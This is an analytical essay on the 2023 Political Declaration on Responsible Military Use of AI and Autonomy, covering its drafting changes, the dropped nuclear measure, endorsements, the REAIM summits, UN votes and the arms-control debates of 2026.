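Measures H and I are linked, because testers need to know what a system is for before they can decide whether it works. This approach suits a program that identifies ships in satellite images better than a general-purpose language model, which staff officers may use for hundreds of tasks that nobody listed in advance. A military could meet Measure H by approving such a model for a few tasks and forbidding the rest, but only if its staff obeyed.

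Because the same ten measures have to cover both a payroll program and a missile, the drafters relied heavily on the words "appropriate" and "appropriately", at least one of which appears in six of the ten. Steene and Jenks defend this wording for testing and safeguards, where it makes sense for the effort to grow with the harm a failure could do. But the wording also lets each state decide for itself what is enough, and other states have no agreed standard for judging whether it has fallen short.

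After the measures, the Declaration lists what endorsing states "will" do, which is firmer language than the "should" used in the measures. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public, keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other countries. None of this creates a legal duty. Existing law still binds these states, and Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration neither adds to that law nor changes it.

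### How the text changed after February

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the first version. Ten of them became the ten measures in the November version. The drafters removed the one on human control over nuclear weapons and moved the other, a promise of continued discussions, to the closing list of commitments.

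Michael Depp of CNAS missed this move when he wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the new text had abandoned the commitment to keep discussing the practices. Endorsing states still promise to do so. The revision did remove a sentence about exports. The February version said the discussions would include how states would apply the practices when they sold military AI to others. This would have been useful to discuss, because Danzig had warned in 2018 that new military technology soon reaches countries that spend less on safety.

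Several smaller changes made the measures easier to accept. In February states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for their armed forces. In November they were to adopt and implement "these principles", meaning the Declaration's own. Those were already public, so there was less to publish, but governments were no longer expected to write their own policies and show them to others, a step the UNIDIR researchers had recommended in 2020 as a way for states to reassure each other.

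The February text called for "effective" legal reviews and similar steps, while the November text calls for "appropriate" ones. The November text no longer says that senior officials must oversee "all" high-consequence systems, but it adds that their oversight must be effective. The clause on care no longer mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. The November measure on training still mentions judgment, but it covers only the people who use a system or approve its use. The February clause also covered the people who develop and deploy it.

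The change to the last measure may matter most in practice. In the February version, states were to design military AI so that it could detect unintended consequences and operators could switch it off. In the November version, these abilities became examples of safeguards that a state might choose. A state could now endorse the Declaration and field a system that nobody can switch off, provided it considered its other safeguards appropriate. In 2021, CNAS had worried about an autonomous vehicle that keeps fighting after its government wants to stop.

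Other changes made the text stronger. The November version added a mention of automation bias and required that defence personnel be able to understand a system's methods and data as well as audit them. The February preamble, reproduced in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), required the use of AI in armed conflict to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The November preamble added that all military use of AI, in peacetime as well as in war, must comply with applicable international law.

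The changes removed the words "publish", "all" and "only" (the February text had said that states would "only" use AI consistently with their legal obligations). These words are small, but they were among the few that would have let an outsider tell whether a state was keeping its promise. Depp attributed most of the changes to haggling over individual words, and was too generous in judging all of them except the nuclear one to be improvements or very minor.

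### The nuclear measure

In the February text, states were to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the same words when the text came out. They match word for word the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in July 2022. The Nuclear Posture Review's version referred to the president, which would have made little sense for other countries.

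The press treated the measure on nuclear weapons as the most important part of the Declaration, and sometimes overstated it. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that the measure would keep AI from any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. The measure required human control and involvement but didn't mention AI, so a state could still have used AI to sort satellite warnings if officers took part in judging them.

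By November the measure was gone, and the revised Declaration didn't mention nuclear weapons. Depp gives the only explanation, writing that many of the governments that signed were reluctant "to legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". He worked at CNAS and doesn't cite a source, so this is an informed outsider's account. Steene helped draft the Declaration, but he and Jenks don't discuss the removal in their commentary. There seems to be no public official explanation.

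Depp's account is still plausible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but the measure, like the other eleven, applied to "States" in general. A government without nuclear weapons that endorsed it would have been agreeing to a rule for how others should make decisions about using them. Some governments regard any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and such a rule could look to them like a concession. Britain, which endorsed the revised text, had already made the same promise in 2022 and had no obvious reason to object.

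One reply to the governments that objected is that asking nuclear powers to keep humans in control doesn't mean approving of their weapons. States without nuclear weapons have often pressed the nuclear powers to reduce the risk of accidental war. But the State Department was trying to collect endorsements and would have gained little by insisting on the provision. The United States, Britain and France were bound by their own promise to keep humans in control, with or without the Declaration, and Russia and China weren't among the states preparing to endorse it.

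The removal therefore did not immediately change any state's nuclear policy. But it meant that the endorsing states no longer supported a rule they could later have urged Russia and China to adopt. When asked about AI and nuclear weapons in January 2024, Horowitz referred to the Nuclear Posture Review and the three-power paper, and invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment. Depp suggested raising the measure at the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons.

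### Where the wording came from

Five of the ten measures closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and a sixth follows the directive's senior review.

| Pentagon rule | February 2023 practice | November 2023 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | D: proactive steps to minimise it |
| Traceable: transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | The same list, but only auditable | F: the same list, transparent to and auditable by defence personnel |
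| Reliable: explicit, well-defined uses | Explicit, well-defined uses | H: unchanged |
| Reliable: testing and assurance within those uses, across the life cycle | The same, with "rigorous" testing and monitoring of systems that keep learning | I: the same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Governable: ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to deactivate systems | The same abilities, as a design requirement | J: the same abilities, as examples of safeguards |
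| Directive 3000.09: senior approval of autonomous weapons before development and before fielding | Senior officials oversee all high-consequence military AI | C: senior officials effectively oversee high-consequence military AI |

Measure D was certainly borrowed, because Steene and Jenks say it is based on the equitable principle. They also cite the directive's reviews as an example of what measure C means. For the other four, the evidence is the wording, which is too close to be a coincidence. Measure E, on care, seems related to the responsible principle.

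Some of the November changes match wording in earlier documents. The declaration's call for "deliberate" steps against bias became a call for "proactive" steps, a phrase already used in the bias principle that NATO adopted in October 2021. Many of the first endorsers were NATO members, so the drafters may have just substituted words those governments had approved before. This is a simpler explanation than Depp's, who reads the change as a sign that states wanted to fix bias before it caused harm. The requirement that methods be transparent, which Depp counts as a gain, also restored a word that the February text had left out of the Pentagon's 2020 principle.

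Measure C is broader than the directive but less demanding. It covers any high-consequence AI, including software that isn't part of a weapon. But a minister who received a yearly briefing on a system could claim to oversee it, whereas the directive requires two rounds of signatures from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials for a new autonomous weapon.

### The Declaration and the think-tank proposals

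The CNAS report of January 2021 is the best test of how much the think tanks achieved, because it had the longest list of measures and one of its authors helped produce the Declaration. The table leaves out Track II dialogue because it is unofficial.

| CNAS proposal, 2021 | In the Declaration? |
|---|---|
| Promoting norms for responsible use | Yes |
| Code of conduct or statement of principles | Yes, the Declaration is one |
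| Public emphasis on testing | Yes, in measure I |
| Publishing testing procedures | Only a promise to release "appropriate information" |
| Common international testing standards | No |
| Shared civilian research on AI safety | No |
| Talks between militaries | Only discussions among endorsing states |
| Autonomous incidents agreement, possibly with a hotline | No |
| Marking autonomous systems | No |
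| Areas closed to autonomous systems | No |
| Human control over nuclear launch | In February only |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels | No |

The proposals in the Declaration are measures a government can carry out alone, and the Pentagon was already doing so. Most of the proposals left out need another military to cooperate, and several are useful only if that military belongs to a rival. A hotline for drone accidents between the United States and Britain, for example, would be of little use because there is little fear of war between them.

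The declaration's general scope helps explain why it has no detailed rules about incidents, but doesn't fully explain why it never mentions them. The 1972 naval agreement was between two countries, and its signal codes and yearly reviews would have been out of place in a text that covers payroll software. Horowitz also treated talks with China as a separate matter. In January 2024 he welcomed the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to resume contacts between their armed forces and discuss AI safety, and said such contacts reduce the risk of miscalculation. Still, endorsing states could have promised to notify each other, or any affected country, when an autonomous system malfunctioned near foreign forces. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea shows that many countries can agree on rules for incidents in a single non-binding text.

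The Pentagon also had its own reasons to avoid limits on where and how its machines operated. By the second half of 2023 it had begun Replicator, its plan to field autonomous systems in large numbers, and Horowitz's office helped ensure that the systems suited competition with China. The American fact sheet accompanying the November text listed preserving the right to self-defence, and states' ability to develop and use military AI, among the Declaration's goals. A closed area in the South China Sea would have been hard to reconcile with either Replicator or American views on freedom of navigation. Officials might have resisted the missing proposals for these reasons, but there is no record that anyone put them forward during the drafting.

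As a confidence-building measure, the Declaration is weakest in what it lets other countries see. Steene and Jenks explain that the openness in Measure F is for a state's own defence personnel, and that people outside the defence establishment need not be able to audit anything. The only outward transparency is the promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". Reports of the February text mention only a public commitment to the practices, so this promise was probably added later. It sets no deadline or format and doesn't list what to include, so a state could meet it with a press release. By comparison, Europe's Vienna Document gives a state 48 hours to answer a question about unusual troop movements.

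Evidence of a rival's careful testing was supposed to slow the race to the bottom on safety. The Declaration gives a Chinese planner an American promise to test rigorously, which the planner cannot check and may well not believe. American planners learn nothing about Chinese testing from the Declaration, since China has promised nothing under it. Allies may learn a good deal more by comparing methods at the meetings of endorsing states, but the race-to-the-bottom argument was about rivals.

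The Declaration still meets the CNAS definition of a confidence-building measure, which includes actions that one state takes alone to build trust. The benefits that Horowitz and Scharre expected from a public statement of principles are real, and may be largest in countries that had no policy on military AI before they endorsed the Declaration. The changes between February and November mostly moved the text towards the loose kind of code that Horowitz and Scharre had predicted states would prefer.

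### How far the think tanks shaped it

The case for influence rests mainly on Horowitz. He proposed a statement of principles in January 2021, joined the Pentagon fifteen months later, and led its work on such a statement. His research very likely affected how he did the job. He may also have helped to persuade colleagues that American principles were worth promoting abroad.

The wording suggests that the think tanks had less influence on the content. The Pentagon adopted its principles eleven months before the CNAS report appeared, and CNAS reprinted them in an appendix. Depp, also at CNAS, described the February text as essentially a restatement of existing American policy. Even the idea of a non-binding code predated Horowitz's time in office, since the United States had recommended one in Geneva in 2021. Horowitz described a "through line" from the Pentagon's AI policies and the revised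 directive to the Declaration. He didn't mention the think-tank reports in that interview, though officials rarely credit their own earlier publications.

A better test of the think tanks' influence is whether the Declaration contains anything that only they had proposed. It does not include the CNAS report's most distinctive proposal, the autonomous incidents agreement, or the nearly as distinctive proposals for marking and closed areas. The nuclear measure was on the CNAS list, but its wording was already in the three-power paper, and it was in the Declaration for only nine months.

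This doesn't show that Horowitz had changed his mind about the missing proposals, since in 2026, back in academic life, he was still recommending a modest version of the incidents agreement. As an official working on the Declaration, he needed colleagues in two departments to agree to say abroad what the Pentagon had already accepted at home. But to get an incidents agreement, he would have had to persuade the US Navy to accept new rules for its uncrewed vessels and then find Chinese officers willing to negotiate when Beijing had cut off most military contacts.

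## Endorsement, criticism and the split over military AI norms, 2023 to 2026

Governments joined the Declaration quickly at first and then slowly. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Steene and Jenks noted that more had joined within days. By mid-November the State Department counted 47, according to the Pentagon news article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The total reached 54 by March 2024. In spring 2026 Horowitz put it at 60 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

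Endorsements came quickly at first because Washington had already negotiated the wording with friendly governments, many of which had accepted similar principles in NATO. The sixty endorsing states make up a little under a third of the UN's membership and do not include China, Russia or India. Britain and France did join, but few people worried about an accidental war between either of them and the United States.

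China instead proposed its own programme, the Global AI Initiative, in October 2023. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a response to the American text. By the end of 2023, the United States and China, the two governments with the most reason to reassure each other, were promoting separate documents.

The Pentagon argued for the Declaration partly on the basis of the cooperation that would follow once states signed. Sasha Baker, then under secretary of defence for policy, said it "creates a community for all states to exchange best practices". Steene and Jenks also expected a "regular dialogue", starting in early 2024, in which endorsing states would share what they had learned.

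### The plenary and its working groups

The State Department held the first plenary meeting on the Declaration in Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then, so at least six of the countries attending had not. The endorsing states planned three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, and chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to chair them.

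If the groups wrote any guidance, it has had little visible effect. It is also hard to find a government that publicly credits the Declaration with changing how it tests or approves military AI. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because endorsing states don't have to report and promised only to release "appropriate information" about what they had done.

The United States would have had little to change, since most of the measures came from its own rules. The same is probably true of NATO members that had adopted the alliance's principles in 2021. Any effect would be easier to see in a country that had no policy before it joined. Suppose such a country buys an uncrewed patrol boat from a foreign manufacturer. Under the Declaration, a senior official should oversee the purchase, and the navy should test the boat for its intended uses rather than rely only on the manufacturer's results.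 The government could publish a page confirming both without revealing anything about the boat. A dozen such pages would have been good evidence that the Declaration was working.

The day before the plenary opened, Shoker and colleagues proposed a more ambitious exchange, in which endorsing states would share the results of evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. They argued that allies who are reluctant to reveal how a system works might still agree to this, because partners would learn how the model behaves but little about how it was built. Governments could also run joint red-team exercises in private, much like diplomatic war games, to observe the model's behaviour. With enough trust, they might later exchange the prompts their testers had used.

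The proposal could also help in a crisis, because other countries would more readily believe that an accident was a malfunction if the weakness behind it had already been disclosed. Horowitz made the same argument about notification. But this works only if the country affected by the accident has seen the disclosure, and China and Russia would not have seen it, because only endorsing states would exchange results. Sharing results with them would be risky, since knowing how a targeting system fails would help them defeat it. Shoker and colleagues warned that both methods give only a partial view of a model, because testers can't try everything. They also wanted AI companies to help design such measures. Two of the four worked at OpenAI, so they had an interest in that recommendation, though it is hard to see how anyone could test these models properly without the companies that build them.

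### Objections and replies

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons objected that the Declaration was weak and would draw effort away from binding rules. The first complaint is largely right if the aim is to ban weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. But a state could build an autonomous weapon designed to kill people and still follow all ten of the Declaration's measures, provided its lawyers approved the weapon, its testers did their work and a senior official oversaw the project.

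The drafters had a different aim, which was to cover all military AI. The Declaration applies to software that suggests targets to a human officer, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. Steene and Jenks also called the text "an important first step, but still only a first step", and endorsing states did promise to refine the measures or add new ones. This was a reasonable reply in 2023, but it depended on further steps, and by 2026 the wording of the measures had not changed since November 2023.

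The charge that the Declaration diverted effort from binding rules is harder to sustain. Endorsing states undertook to promote the measures "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, and some kept pressing for a treaty. Any loss of support for binding rules should have appeared in Austria, which chaired one of the Declaration's working groups, but Austria was also the leading sponsor of UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, records that Austria and 30 co-sponsors won 156 votes for their 2025 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, with 5 against and 8 abstentions.

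The campaigners' argument is stronger when applied to the United States. The Declaration did not cause American opposition to a treaty, which began well before 2023, but it gave American diplomats an alternative to offer. In 2025 they cited the Pentagon's own rules as a reason for the UN to stay out of the subject.

Other critics pointed to the lack of any provision on incidents. The war in Ukraine is weak evidence on how serious this omission is, because the proposed incidents agreement was for encounters between forces that are not at war. Shoker and colleagues observed that the reported use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine had not set off more retaliation than remotely piloted drones had, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, and neither side had much doubt about the other's intentions.

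The most damaging objection to the Declaration as a confidence-building measure is that China and Russia have not joined it. Its defenders had two answers. One is that a norm can start among like-minded states and spread, as Depp and others at CNAS hoped. The other is that rivals who distrust each other can only agree on loose, voluntary measures. Shoker and colleagues listed as advantages that such measures need little initial trust, need no approval from the US Congress, and can be revoked by a government to protest against a competitor's behaviour. They gave the example of Russia, which kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine, under a Cold War arrangement.

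The missile notifications support a narrower conclusion than they drew from them. The notifications are specific, they go to an adversary, and both sides have used them for decades, so Russia would lose something by stopping. The Declaration asked each state to behave well at home and report what it saw fit. A government could therefore drop it and lose almost nothing, and the United States did drop it.

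### The Hague and Seoul

The REAIM summits ran alongside the Declaration, and people often confuse the two. Just Security's July 2026 article *AI in the Military Domain* explains that the Netherlands started the series to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies, researchers and other groups as well as governments. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. This was understandable, but it meant the summits could not directly address accidents between Russian and NATO machines. Russian diplomats later called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others.

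The first two summits each produced a non-binding text that about sixty states supported, and press summaries tend to merge them. A Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* describes the two meetings together and has around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the US", endorsing a "blueprint for action". That is correct only for Seoul. The two texts were:

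- **The Hague, February 2023:** a short "call to action", which both the United States and China endorsed.
- **Seoul, September 2024:** a longer "blueprint for action", which the United States endorsed and China did not.

China joined at first, when the text called for little more than attention to the subject, and dropped out when the text became more detailed. Beijing may have objected to particular provisions or to a process run by American allies, or it may have decided it preferred the UN, where it has more influence. Its later conduct fits the last explanation best but doesn't rule out the others.

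### The American reversal in 2025

In late 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI. Resolution 79/239 recognised the technology's opportunities as well as its risks (Afina and Paoli, 2025, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*). The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored it, and the United States voted in favour.

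A year later the sponsors brought a similar text to the First Committee. It asked states to pursue national, regional and global efforts on the subject, and authorised the secretary-general to organise three days of talks in 2026. The committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, while China voted for it. The General Assembly adopted the text in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations.

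The United States' *Explanation of vote* is unusually blunt, given that the resolution proposed only a meeting. The delegation said Washington would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American "warfighters", and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Klare connects the vote to President Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and to the technology industry's fears that even mild international controls would hold it back.

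The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI in every domain, including the military. As proof, it cited the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its policy on autonomy in weapons, which the delegation described as the first in the world. This November statement is the best indication of where the Pentagon's own rules stood ten months into the new administration. Trump had revoked Biden's general executive order on AI in January 2025, but the autonomous weapons directive and the 2020 principles did not depend on that order.

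Outsiders have little evidence of whether militaries strictly follow the rules they cite. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, during the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Only people inside the Pentagon know whether it tested and audited the software as its principles require.

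Even if American practice is the best in the world, that doesn't reassure a rival who can't see it. When the Cold War navies signed the 1972 agreement, neither did so because it thought its own crews were badly trained.

The delegation said the United States welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN". The Declaration fit that description, and it was also American in origin, voluntary, and based on the rules the delegation had just praised. Yet by July 2026, Just Security reported, Washington had "suspended" its efforts on the Declaration despite "considerable traction among like-minded states". It isn't clear when this happened or who decided it.

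The suspension left the endorsing states as politically committed as before, and nothing in the text prevents Canada or Austria from calling the others together. But the State Department had convened the only plenary meeting on record, and the United States was among the chairs of the working groups, so the other members would have to continue without the government that had invited them. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, still listed the Declaration among existing confidence-building measures and credited it with having "started the process" of creating shared norms, which is a fair description of 2023 and 2024.

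### A Coruña, February 2026

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, gave the United States another chance to engage outside the UN. On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a commitment to 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, strict testing and training for the people who operate the systems. The signatories would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". Most of this overlaps with the Declaration, and the national security condition gives governments about as much discretion over what to share as the Declaration's phrase "appropriate information" does.

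The Straits Times reported three explanations for the low number. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even if they were not legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. None of these is an official American or Chinese explanation of why those two governments did not sign.

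Brekelmans's comparison fits no better than the one the National Security Commission on AI made in 2021. A military that tests its systems and trains its operators generally gets better weapons, so it has reason to do both even if Russia and China do neither. His description would fit a promise to keep certain weapons out of service, but the 20 principles contained no such promise. Afina's explanation seems more likely, since governments often dislike being held to specific wording, regardless of how hard it is to comply.

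More countries signed later, and by July 2026 the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 endorsing states, still without the United States or China. The list is rough evidence that transatlantic tension may explain a few absences, but not a drop from about sixty to 45. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, are all missing, as one would expect if some allies were afraid of annoying Washington. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, signed, as did Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, which rely on American forces in Asia.

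Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on the list. Pakistan's main rival, India, is not, and Ukraine signed without Russia. Greece and Turkey are the only obvious rivals who both signed. Their aircraft have had dangerous encounters over the Aegean for decades, so rules about uncrewed aircraft might be useful to them. But the 20 principles, as reported, cover how each country manages its own systems and don't include such rules.

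The table shows how the positions of the three largest nuclear powers shifted.

| Text or meeting | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | Issued it, later suspended its efforts | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
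| UN resolution on military AI, late 2025 | Against | In favour | Against |
| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not invited |
| UN talks in Geneva, June 2026 | Absent | Attended | Attended |

The Hague call to action is the only text that both Washington and Beijing supported, and it was the least demanding. No text in the table has the support of all three.

REAIM has proved more durable than the Declaration. Its hosts change, so no single government can suspend it. In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would hold a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected the one in A Coruña to be the last. According to Just Security, the United States supports REAIM less than before but has not rejected it as it has rejected a UN role.

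### The Geneva talks of June 2026

The talks that the General Assembly had asked for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare calls them the first such gathering on military AI under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Many participants raised the worries about speed and malfunction that had motivated the think-tank proposals.

Participants agreed much less about what to do. Some wanted a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Others preferred voluntary steps, such as exchanging information or pledging to keep AI out of decisions about killing people. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed that they should keep talking, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to work out proposals for the General Assembly in the autumn.

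According to Just Security, most states at the talks wanted a permanent UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, as the obvious form. Several argued that the group should stick to specific topics, such as confidence-building measures and the design of responsible systems. During the talks, UNIDIR also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent center in Geneva for research and dialogue that has no power to negotiate.

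The large powers held back for different reasons. The United States objected to the UN itself. Earlier in 2026 it had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states discuss disarmament, and this limited the commission to informal meetings about its working methods. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and proposed holding it in the same commission. An article in Just Security suggested that this proposal might be mischievous, since the United States had just kept the commission from doing its normal work.

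China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. Its vote and attendance make it look more cooperative than the other two, but supporting a process commits a government to very little until the process produces a text. Just Security expected China to be wary of anything that might limit its military advantages, and China had recently declined to sign the A Coruña principles.

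Much of the disagreement over where to hold talks is about which states can block a result. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so 167 states could pass one over American and Russian opposition. The Disarmament Commission works by consensus, so any one country can prevent agreement. Just Security suggested that a consensus rule might draw the United States and Russia into a new process, because they would know they could block anything they disliked.

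Requiring consensus would be a serious drawback for a treaty banning weapons, because the states with the most to lose could veto it. It is a smaller drawback for confidence-building measures. If Russia votes against a rule about warning other navies of drone patrols and then ignores it, the rule reassures nobody about Russian drones, however large the majority. Consensus would probably produce a thin text, but confidence-building measures help only if rivals use them.

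Timing also made the choice harder. The First Committee was due to meet in October 2026, before a November conference that would decide the future of the older, separate talks on autonomous weapons. Many governments did not want to commit to a new process on military AI until they knew what would happen to those talks. According to Just Security, a new process would probably win broad support but might not come soon.

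### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

The older talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts had worked on autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2016. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to the ICRC. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of that year.

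The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus.

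The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding text was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result weakened. Both sides have a point, since states have agreed to draft a text after a decade of discussion, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block the treaty in 2028.

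## Human control of nuclear weapons in diplomacy after the Declaration, 2023 to 2026

The nuclear measure was dropped from the Political Declaration in November 2023, the month President Biden met President Xi in California. Press reports before the meeting said the two leaders would promise to keep AI out of drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such promise, but they agreed to reopen contacts between their armed forces and to hold government talks on the risks of AI.

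When their leaders met in Peru on 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the context of developing military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes this wording and attributes it to both governments. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of a summit, and the accounts often differ, so a shared phrase on a nuclear subject was an achievement.

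The commitment was also narrow, and commentators have tended to overstate it. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. However, the 2022 paper by the three Western powers doesn't mention AI, and the 2024 wording keeps a human in charge of the decision but doesn't exclude software that helps the human make it.

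### What a pledge about the decision leaves out

In a nuclear launch, sensors report a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, advisers set out the options, a leader chooses, and officers pass on the order and the targets. The phrase Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the leader's choice. Either government could let AI scan satellite data for missile launches, predict the enemy's next move, rank the leader's options and select the targets without breaking that commitment. The promise the United States had already made on its own in 2022 is wider, because it also covers actions critical to "informing" and "executing" the decision.

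There is a reasonable case for leaving early warning out. Horowitz also suggests that states keep a human in the loop for launch but may use AI to recognise patterns in warning data. A program that detects a launch sooner gives a leader more time to think. But its builders would have to train it on simulated attacks. A government that trusted it completely might also cut watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position to doubt it.

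An example with invented figures shows how much a launch decision depends on what happens before it. Suppose a warning program detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm on such a day would be right only about one time in 100. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 1,000 a day, the same alarm would be right about 91 times in 100. The alarm looks the same in both cases, so a leader has to know the political situation and how often the program errs to interpret it. A leader who knows only that the program is "99 per cent reliable" may launch by mistake, even though a human controlled the decision, as the 2024 phrase requires.

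The phrase also doesn't cover the threat AI might pose to the weapons. Drones and linked sensors could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing missile submarines. A government that expects to lose its weapons this way has a reason to fire them early. Horowitz doubts that the tracking will work well enough soon. A mobile launcher can move while the attacker is relaying its position and sending a missile, and an underwater drone quiet enough to escape notice has limited power and difficulty communicating. But leaders could act on the fear of losing their weapons before the technology works.

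Faster conventional war could have a similar effect. If leaders think AI could defeat their armies in days, or kill the leaders themselves before they can give orders, they may decide to launch on warning or to delegate launch authority to commanders in advance. A human would still order every launch, but that person would have less time to decide or a lower rank.

### Why other governments cannot check it

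The United States can count Chinese missile silos by satellite, but the images can't show whether a person or a program would order a launch. Officers may staff the command post in either case. An exercise would show what those officers do that day, but it wouldn't reveal an automatic mode that the government switches on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union reportedly planned to do with its Perimeter retaliation system.

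Inspection wouldn't solve the problem of verifying human control. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival study its system for transmitting launch orders, because the rival could use that knowledge to block them. An inspector who did get in would see the software only as it was that day, and the state could change it afterwards. The proposed rules for drones at sea avoid this difficulty by regulating how the drones behave. That approach wouldn't work for nuclear command, because only a launch would show whether a human was in control.

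### Who has least reason to automate

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability have the least reason to accept the risks of AI, applying an argument about automation that he made with colleagues in 2019. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to automate, and thinks US confidence in its own second strike may explain why senior US officials have shown so little enthusiasm for automation.

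Horowitz also treats the type of government as a separate influence. An autocrat may dislike giving power to a machine, but Horowitz expects the autocrat's distrust of soldiers to matter more as the machines improve.

Russia doesn't fit the argument about retaliation well. Its large arsenal is spread across silos, submarines and mobile launchers, so it should be confident that it could retaliate, yet it has shown more interest than most states in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That motive differs from fear of a disarming strike, so confidence in retaliation alone can't explain the most important case. Britain and China don't fit well either. Their missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, which makes them more exposed than American ones, yet both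 governments have promised human control. Horowitz treats his argument as a prediction and says the evidence is yet to come.

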